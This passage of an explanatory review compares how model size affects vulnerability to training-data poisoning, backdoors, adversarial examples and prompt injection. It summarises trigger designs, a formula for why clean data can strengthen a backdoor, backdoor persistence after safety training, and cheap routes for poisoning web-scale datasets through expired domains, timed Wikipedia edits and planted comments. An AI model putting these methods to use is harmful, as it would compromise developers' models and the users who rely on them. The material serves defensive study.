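| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
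| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if model size made no difference. Bowen and colleagues don't specify the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 0.15 higher on harmful answers. If it is base 10, the model scores 0.063 higher. Either difference is modest on a scale from 0 to 1.

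The backdoor slope is also positive, but it could easily be due to chance. Its lowest p-value, after the second pass, was 0.056, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The other p-values may be too low. The group describes its standard errors in two different ways, one treating the 24 models as independent and the other treating the eight families as independent. With only eight families, the second method often makes results look more certain than they are.

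### The exception of Gemma 2

In Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, the larger versions learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results for all eight families, and the most extreme of eight noisy results usually looks more extreme than it really is. They corrected for this with a statistical method that pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. After the correction, the probability that larger versions of Gemma 2 really do learn less was 96% for harmful answers, more than 99.9% for political bias and 64% for the backdoor.

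Without Gemma 2, the trend towards greater vulnerability was significant on all three datasets after five passes. But leaving out the one exception after seeing the data naturally strengthens the trend in the rest.

The exception may be due mainly to the smallest version of Gemma 2, which was more vulnerable than other models of its size. Bowen and colleagues also suggest distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a larger one, as a possible cause. They didn't test either explanation.

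### Other explanations for the trend

The scoring method may account for part of the trend. A model's score for harmful answers rises if it complies more often or if its answers are more specific and convincing. A large model that complies as often as a small one therefore scores higher if it writes better answers. Subtracting the score from before fine-tuning doesn't solve this, because a model that refuses at first scores close to zero however capable it is. The backdoor score also depends on the quality of the code.

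Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, or their safety training may be easier to undo. The second explanation can't account for the sentiment errors that Wan and colleagues planted, since safety training doesn't teach models to avoid such errors.

The training method could matter too. Bowen's group used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They think full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters, would be unlikely to give very different results. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) found a large difference in *PoisonForge*, where their attacks succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. They attribute this to LoRA concentrating the updates in fewer directions, where the poison has more relative influence. But their learning rate was ten times higher for LoRA, and in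 Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a lower learning rate greatly increased the amount of poison needed. None of these experiments shows whether model size would have the same effect with full fine-tuning.

### Differences between families

Sun and colleagues tested 12 models from five developers, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. The attack, which used no trigger phrase, aimed to make the model mention a particular thing, such as a year or an animal, whenever it did one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title.

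The group tried 16 versions of the attack on the poem task. The average success rates, in order of model size within each release series, were:

| Series | Parameters | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion | 30.1%, 37.1%, 52.2%, 47.6% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 and 8 billion | 33.7%, 46.5% |
| Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | 3 and 8 billion | 41.6%, 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 and 9 billion | 38.4%, 35.8% |
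| Mistral | 7 billion | 25.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 9 billion | 32.7% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that vulnerability has no consistent relationship with size. Across the three tasks they studied, the correlation between model size and attack success was 0.05 after adjusting for the design of the attack, which is not statistically significant. But they sorted the models into three size classes and didn't adjust for family. In the table, the larger model within a series is usually more vulnerable. Gemma 2 is again an exception, though by less than three percentage points. Mistral and Qwen 3 differ by about 20 points at nearly the same size. Such large differences between families can hide a moderate effect of size when all the models are analysed together.

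The design of the attack mattered more than either. When the attack used one fixed word, mentioning it five times in each poisoned example instead of once raised the average success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%. With a single mention, asking for 1,000 words instead of 100 cut the average success rate from 33.7% to 11.4%. Two datasets with 10 poisoned examples each can therefore contain very different amounts of poison.

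### Poisoned reasoning

In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data used to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They changed only the steps in the poisoned examples and kept the questions and correct final answers. For instance, the steps in a chemistry problem might mention a fictional textbook.

After training on 1,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned, a model with 14 billion parameters recommended the textbook in 79.0% of answers about chemistry study materials and never on other subjects. The poison could also affect subjects that weren't in the poisoned examples. After training on chemistry problems whose steps promoted a privacy product, the model recommended the product in 69.0% of answers about online privacy. False ideas were harder to plant, with a false chemical concept appearing in 43.0% of answers and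 a false claim about online privacy in 22.0%.

The group repeated the attack with the same data on four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The attack succeeded more often on the larger models. The training also made the two smaller models worse at standard reasoning tests, while the two larger ones improved. This pattern supports the data-efficiency explanation, since the larger models learned more of both the useful reasoning and the attacker's behaviour from the same 1,000 examples.

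### Persistence in larger models

Later training may remove a backdoor even if it was easy to plant. Bowen and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave the next. They say safety training removed this behaviour less effectively from larger models. They warn that backdoors could become both easier to plant and harder to remove as models grow, although their own evidence on planting backdoors is weak.

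Later results on model size are mixed. Hu and colleagues found that a planted command survived clean training better in larger models, but the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested lost most of a planted preference.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tested whether the attack survived further training, but they used a different kind of training for each model size. Three more passes over clean reasoning data lowered the attack success rate in the 14-billion-parameter model only from 81% to 80%. Two passes of preference training on mathematics lowered it in the 3-billion-parameter model from 60% to 51%. The preference training also lowered the smaller model's score on a mathematics test from 63.8% to 51.2%, so it may have damaged the model generally instead of removing the planted behaviour.

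### Clean data that strengthens poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data made the poison work, although developers usually expect clean data to dilute poison or leave it unaffected. The paper's main experiment used subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to it.

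The group instructed Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Every request included the same first name, which served as the trigger. The group kept only answers that contained nothing but numbers, so the poisoned data contained no German. To produce clean data, they had the same model continue similar lists without the German instruction, using requests with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned the original model on different mixtures of poisoned and clean data.

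The model never answered ordinary questions in German after training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone. With 100,000 clean examples added to the training set, it answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question included the trigger name, and never when the question included a different name or no name.

The model still gave no German answers after training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as with the mixture, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. Even 100,000 poisoned examples without clean data produced German at most 4.0% of the time. When the group removed the names from all the examples, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

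The poisoning worked only when the clean data resembled the poison. When general instructions and answers replaced the clean number lists, the model produced no German. In shorter runs, replacing half of the clean lists with general data lowered the rate of German from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

The effect isn't limited to subliminal learning. In one test, the poisoned examples paired requests for a bird species with names from the 1830s that are no longer in use. After training on 600 such examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered other questions in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time when the trigger name was present. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised this to 71.9%. These figures are probably too high, because the language model used to judge the answers was lenient. The researchers checked 220 of a second model's answers that the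 judge had counted as successes, and agreed with only 55.5% of them.

A small classifier of handwritten digits behaved similarly. The group added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. That share rose to 60.5% after the group added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4.

A developer who checked each source of data separately, by fine-tuning a model on it alone, would have found nothing wrong with the 5,000 number lists.

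### How clean data reveals the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Suppose the model's tendency to answer in German is the sum of two parts: t, which comes from the task of continuing number lists, and g, which comes from the trigger name. A poisoned example has both features and requires t + g = 1. A clean example has only the task and requires t = 0. Training then minimises

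P(1 − t − g)² + Ct² + at² + cg²

where P is the number of poisoned examples and C the number of clean ones. The last two terms are the penalty. The group assumes that c is much larger than a, because the task takes up most of the prompt while the name is only one word. A small change in the model is therefore enough to link German to the task, while linking it to the name takes a larger one. They use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration.

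With no clean data, any split between t and g with the same sum fits the examples equally well, so the penalty determines the split. It makes t 30 times as large as g, because 1,500 / 50 = 30. With 5,000 poisoned examples, t is 0.96 and g is 0.03, so the model has linked German almost entirely to number lists. A request for a story, for example, contains the name but no number list, so only g counts, and the model answers in English.

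If the developer adds 100,000 clean examples, a large t would cause an error on every one of them. Training reduces t to 0.01 and increases g to 0.76, so the name alone now makes the model answer in German. The general solution is

g = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

where q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. When q is 0, clean data makes no difference.

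| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Effect of the task, t | Effect of the name, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000, unrelated | 0.96 | 0.03 |

The group examined the internal signals of two of the trained models and found changes that fit this explanation. In the model trained on poison alone, the signals shifted slightly towards German whichever name the question contained. In the model trained on the mixture, they shifted about six times as far when the question contained the trigger name, and hardly at all for other names.

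The formula also predicts that in a dataset of fixed size, the backdoor is strongest at an intermediate poison rate. The experiments confirmed this but found a different peak. The formula puts it at 50% poison for closely matched clean data, but in two sets of runs with 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest on average at 30% and 35%.

The formula also doesn't explain why enough poison can work without clean data. The smaller model Gemma 3 4B learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples alone, but g stays near 0.03 in the formula, however many poisoned examples are used.

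### Minimum count and batch size

Adding clean data can't make up for having too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B never answered in German when 400 poisoned examples were included. With 500, the average of each run's best rate was 21.3%, and with 1,500 it was 78.0%. The formula predicts that g rises gradually between 400 and 500 poisoned examples, from 0.21 to 0.25. The jump in German answers would make sense if g has to reach a certain level before the model starts answering in German.

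The minimum also seems to depend on the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update. The group trained Qwen3-8B three times at each of five batch sizes, always with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples. With batches of 16, 32 or 64, which contain at most 0.32 poisoned examples on average, the model never answered in German. With batches of 128, which contain 0.64 on average, German answers reached 30% in one run and stayed at zero in the other two. With batches of 256, which contain 1.27, they reached 24% in two runs and 2% in the third.

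Smaller batches mean more updates, so a lack of training doesn't explain why the backdoor failed at the smallest batch sizes. The model seems to need about one poisoned example per batch to learn the backdoor when only 500 examples are poisoned. More clean data can then weaken the backdoor by leaving fewer poisoned examples in each batch. At a batch size of 128, the backdoor's best success rates in two runs fell from 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean examples to 0% and 2% with 200,000.

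This isn't a strict rule. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the best rates stayed between 42% and 62% even when batches contained an average of only 0.48 of them. The figure of 500 is also rough, because results near the minimum vary so much between runs.

### Count, percentage or contrast

In another experiment, Clarke's group used the same poisoned data with and without a trigger, which was an instruction to misbehave placed before each poisoned example. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. The clean data consisted of general instructions and answers.

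| Trigger in the poisoned data | Clean examples | Harmful answers without the trigger | Harmful answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 19.0–25.0% | Not applicable |
| No | 30,000 | 3.4–6.4% | Not applicable |
| Yes | 30,000 | 3.3–5.4% | 49.4–54.2% |

The untrained model gave harmful answers 4.8% of the time, so the clean data almost completely removed the effect of poison that had no trigger. When the poison included a trigger, the harmful behaviour remained but appeared only when the trigger was present. A trigger that instructs the model to misbehave may encourage harmful answers by itself, but a meaningless tag also worked as a trigger. With 6,000 poisoned examples and the same clean data, the model gave harmful answers 38.7% to 43.5% of the time with the tag and at most 3.6% without it.

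The ridge regression suggests why. Without a trigger, there is no g, and the solution for closely matched data is

t = P / (P + C + a)

Apart from the small constant a, this is the percentage of poisoned examples. With a trigger, g rises at first as clean data provides contrast, then levels off at a value that depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues use the regression only for the case with a trigger, but with their constants and 1,000 poisoned examples, the two cases compare as follows:

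| Clean examples | Effect without a trigger, t | Effect with a trigger, g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Percentage therefore seems to matter most when the clean examples directly contradict the planted behaviour. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference in instruction data and found that success followed the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number.

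The number of poisoned examples seems to matter most when a trigger separates them from the clean data and they teach the behaviour clearly. If the model could link the behaviour to something in those examples other than the trigger, contrast matters.

Clarke and colleagues cite one result that doesn't fit as neatly. Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a backdoor through human preference data, and the attack failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned, even though it used a trigger. If the dataset stayed the same size, a lower percentage also meant fewer poisoned examples, so we can't tell from this result whether the percentage or the number mattered.

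Not all attacks need about one poisoned example per batch, either. Souly and colleagues pretrained their largest model on data with only about one poisoned document per billion tokens, far less than one per batch, yet the gibberish backdoor still worked. Those documents contained the gibberish itself, whereas the number lists contained no German, so the hidden signal may need more poison in each batch to have an effect.

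## Experiments on manipulation through a model's input

An attacker who can't change the training data may be able to manipulate a trained model through its input. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, with small changes that make a model misclassify it. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a language model processes, such as an email, which the model follows as if the user had given it. Larger models resist these attacks better in some experiments, but training models against the attacks has produced the clearest gains.

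### Image classifiers and capacity

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained image classifiers on attacked images. Instead of the average loss on unchanged images, their method, adversarial training, minimises the average of the worst loss that a permitted change δ could cause:

minimise the average of [ max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

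At each training step, software looks for a small change to each image that greatly increases the loss, and the model learns from the changed image. The model therefore has to give the right label to a whole region around each image. A straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through small squares drawn around the points. Separating the squares takes a more complicated boundary, which requires a model with more capacity.

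To test this, the group repeatedly doubled the size of a small network for MNIST. With ordinary training, even the smallest networks learned to classify the digits. When the group trained them against a strong attack, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, while larger ones learned to resist the attack. The best MNIST network correctly classified 98.8% of clean images and 89.3% of images under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%.

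Capacity helped much less without adversarial training. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that robustness rose consistently with size in adversarially trained models, but peaked at a middle size in models trained without it. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), larger networks seemed more resistant to some attacks, but showed no real improvement against a different kind of attack.

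### A minimum size for smooth models

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs a certain number of parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. A small L means that no small change to an image can alter the output much. For n training examples with d coordinates each and a model with p parameters, L must be at least of the order of

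√(nd / p)

ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise. Keeping L near 1 therefore takes about n × d parameters. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, which gives about 47 million. By the same formula, a model with only 60,000 parameters has an L of at least about 28.

The proof starts with a single fixed function. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value for almost all inputs, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. Its chance of fitting all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ enough to matter, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is then at most about

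e^(p − nd/L²)

which is close to zero unless p is at least about nd/L².

The theorem gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for a smooth fit. Someone could take a small, easily fooled model and add 47 million parameters that have no effect on its output. The new model would be large enough but just as easy to fool. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training will find a smooth fit when one exists.

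A model can also avoid the size requirement by not fitting the noise, because the theorem applies only when the labels are partly random and the model fits them more closely than it could by learning the true pattern alone. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early may prevent such a close fit. They also assume that the inputs are spread out in a particular way, as points on a high-dimensional sphere are. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the result to data with more extreme values, under an extra condition on capacity.

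For some data, no model of any size can fit the points smoothly. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* that for n points in d dimensions, the Lipschitz constant L is in the worst case at least of the order of n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has. For 10,000 points in two dimensions, that is of the order of 100. If those points fill a unit square, neighbours are about 0.01 apart, so a function that gives neighbours different labels has to be steep.

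The figure of 47 million is probably too high for MNIST in practice. Bubeck and Sellke note that in the experiments by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest counting only the ways handwritten digits vary, perhaps 15 to 150, instead of all 784 pixels. That gives 0.9 to 9 million parameters. For ImageNet, similar reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion, far more than the robust networks of the time had. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

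### Language models with and without adversarial training

The theorem covers small changes to numerical inputs, not text that an attacker adds to a prompt. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as detecting spam. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had been right before it, so mistakes on clean text didn't count as vulnerability.

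Without adversarial training, the effect of model size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, size made no difference. Vulnerability varied less with size among Qwen2.5 models than among Pythia models.

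Spending more computing time on the attack had a much more regular effect. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rose approximately as a power of the computing time κ:

odds ≈ c × κ^a

If a were 0.5, 100 times as much computing would multiply the odds of success by ten, raising a success rate of 1% to about 9%. Larger models always take more computing to attack in absolute terms, because the attacker has to run them.

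Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked text, in rounds of 1,000 examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each round required more. They kept any advantage they had at the start but did not increase it.

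Larger models were also more robust to some attacks that differed from those used in training. When the adversarial text appeared slightly earlier in the prompt than it had in training, larger models kept most of their robustness, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. When the text appeared at the beginning of the prompt, the training did not reliably protect any model.

The group calculated how much computing an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one input. At every model size, doubling the computing used for adversarial training increased the amount the attacker needed, but less than doubled it. An attacker who also doubled their computing would therefore succeed more often. But for a given amount of adversarial training, larger models took more computing to attack, so defence could eventually require less computing than attack if both trends continue. This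 is an extrapolation from experiments on one type of defence, mostly with classifiers.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also measured how much effort attacks took, using chatbot versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The benefit of size again varied with the type of attack.

### Prompt injection in open models

Several tests in 2026 compared prompt injection across models whose sizes are public. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested seven models that assess safety notices for pilots. The attack success rates were all between 52.9% and 63.9%, with no trend by size:

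| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion parameters: 63.9% | 70 billion: 63.2% |
| gpt-oss | 20 billion parameters: 57.1% | 120 billion: 56.7% |

Each rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

Other tests found different patterns. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), the success rate was 47.0% for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and 42.5% with 14 billion, although the larger model was compressed. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that larger models were usually more vulnerable when used to rank search results. Vulnerability rose fairly steadily with size in Gemma 3 but irregularly in Qwen3, where one attack worked 99.9% of the time on the smallest version, more often than on any larger one.

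*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that larger models resisted attacks much better. Its 94 attack prompts succeeded 31% to 71% of the time against four models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and never against six models with 3 to 7 billion. But the prompts came from public sources, and resistance to known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. One of the six was Mistral 7B, but in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model succeeded 83.8% of the time.

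The choice of test can affect the attack success rate more than a large difference in model size does. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a rate of 27.1% in *Readable Before Actionable*, 63.9% on the pilots' notices and 85.5% in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*.

A low attack success rate may also mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attacker's instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which tested 13 models on web pages, warns that some models failed before producing a usable answer. Even so, small models followed the injected instructions most often, 4.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for medium-sized models and 1.2% for large ones. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests for agents, the attack success rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 Nano's weakness might explain that gap, but the rates alone can't show whether it does.

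### Commercial models and safety training

Commercial developers rarely publish parameter counts, so comparisons of their models rely on product tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper option and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested all three in July 2026 on a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan and government institutes. In October, Anthropic (2026) added results for newer Claude models in its Transparency Hub. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

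| Model | Tier | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Small | 83.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Small | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Large | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Large | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Fastest | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Lower-cost | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagship | 20.0% |

Within each generation shown here, the more capable model is more robust. But robustness differs far more between the two Haiku models than between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The newer Haiku is also more robust than OpenAI's flagship from July. So size or capability alone can't explain the results, although successive versions of Haiku may differ in much more than safety training.

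OpenAI's three models rank in the opposite order in its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These are average rates per attempt from different attacks, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures. The apparent benefit of a higher tier can therefore depend on the test.

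OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, and credits adversarial training for the improvement. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used GPT-Red's tests to measure the result. Astra is also more capable than its predecessor, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training. Howe and colleagues provide better evidence of that effect because they measured the same models before and after adversarial training.

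*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on an independent competition, concluded that a model's family and training recipe affect robustness more than its general capability does. Attackers eventually succeeded against every model in the competition.

These rates also depend on the attacker's skill and persistence. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

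### Longer reasoning

Reasoning before acting uses more computing without changing a model's size. Howe and colleagues cite earlier work by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that this extra computing reliably improves robustness. Anthropic's July tests included the same models with and without reasoning, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded when the models had no additional safeguards.

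| Model | Reasoning | Coding | Operating a computer | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 0.29% | 6.04% | 1.01% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 0.41% | 0.39% | 4.30% |

Turning on reasoning more than halved the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding but nearly doubled it in browsing. It made little difference in most of the other comparisons. These results don't support a general rule that longer reasoning protects a model, though the tests switched reasoning on or off without varying its length.

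The browsing tests also show that safeguards outside the model can add a lot of protection. Claude Mythos 5, which is more capable than Sonnet 5, followed injected instructions in 29.7% of attempts with reasoning enabled. After Anthropic added software that checks incoming text and blocks dangerous actions, no attack succeeded against either model.

### Comparison with poisoning

As with poisoning, a model's family often affects its vulnerability more than its size does. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was about 20 percentage points less vulnerable than Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap between families when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

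Data efficiency helps whoever supplies the training examples, whether defender or attacker. Howe's larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, while in most fine-tuning experiments the larger models learned more of the attacker's behaviour from the same poisoned data. A large model could therefore be easier both to protect against hostile inputs and to poison.

Mądry's networks needed extra capacity to withstand changes to their inputs, but Manoj and Blum proved that backdoors also need spare capacity. The two results are compatible because a model that must give the right answer throughout a region around every example is less able to learn exceptions there.

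Souly and colleagues needed about as many poisoned documents for a small model as for a large one, but an attacker who searches for a hostile input by running the target model needs more compute when that model is larger. This protection disappears if an attack developed on one model also works on others, as many attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark do.

Developers can also generate hostile inputs, see which ones work and train the model to resist them. They usually can't do this for backdoors, because they have nothing to train on unless they know the trigger or guess the planted behaviour. Safety training creates another dataset that an attacker could poison, as Sanderson and colleagues did.

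## Observations of real training data and suppliers

In most poisoning experiments, researchers put the poisoned examples into the training set themselves. A real attacker has to get them past whoever collects and filters the data. Studies of public datasets suggest that this is often cheap, and text from activists' tools has already reached at least one of these datasets. None of these studies shows that planted data changed a deployed model.

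### Links that change hands

Many large image datasets are only lists of links and captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and legally difficult. Each user downloads the images from those links, sometimes years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different images from the addresses still on the list.

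In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for expired domains in ten web-scale image datasets. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset by buying such domains for $60 a year or less. That is roughly 41,000 of the about 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

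To check that people still downloaded these datasets, the group bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The true number may be higher, because they counted only visitors who requested at least 90% of the listed images on the purchased domains.

This attacker controls the images but not the captions, so must pick images whose captions already suit the purpose. In a simulation on a private copy of LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches images with text. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time. Attacks intended to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

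The group also looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, one domain matched, but its new owner was a speculator who showed advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images on 4.2 million domains had changed within a year. The group inspected a few thousand of those domains and found nothing malicious. They would probably have found a large, crude attack this way, but could easily have missed one on 1,000 images.

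### What dataset maintainers changed

For each image, a maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The user's download program then discards every image whose hash no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download program. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

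Hashes help only if people check them. Two older collections of faces had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Strict checking also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Resizing an image or saving it in another format breaks the match. A looser comparison would keep more images, but attackers can design images to pass it. Hashes also don't protect against images that were already poisoned when the maintainer catalogued them.

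Volunteers usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, but dataset builders use periodic copies of the site, which preserve any vandalism present when the copy is made. The copying followed a predictable schedule, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed malicious edits to it could get them into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and thought such high rates unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts.

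They suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day and applying moderators' corrections before release. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to how articles are copied.

### From web page to training set

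Text must pass several filters before it is used to train a language model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would survive them. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. They replaced existing comments in saved copies to avoid vandalising real sites, then applied the filters used to produce Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

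| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

Most of the loss comes from pages without comments. If an attacker targets only pages with comments, the chance of reaching the training set is about 4%. The filters are applied to whole pages, so whether a planted comment gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page. Pages with planted comments passed the last three filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments.

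At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset, and could post on only about 6,400 of them. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor. But the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, about a thirtieth as long as Souly's documents, and the estimate doesn't account for sites that block automated posting or delete spam. Question-and-answer labels would also make the comments easy to filter out, and without those labels, clean fine-tuning removed almost all of the comments' effect in the two largest models tested.

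Advertisements were not a useful route for attackers, because they usually load after the rest of the page and Common Crawl stores the page without them. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed most of the signal from planted gibberish, but about two thirds of false or slanted claims kept their meaning. Rewriting is therefore less useful against propaganda, because the model is supposed to preserve what a text claims.

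### Activists' tools

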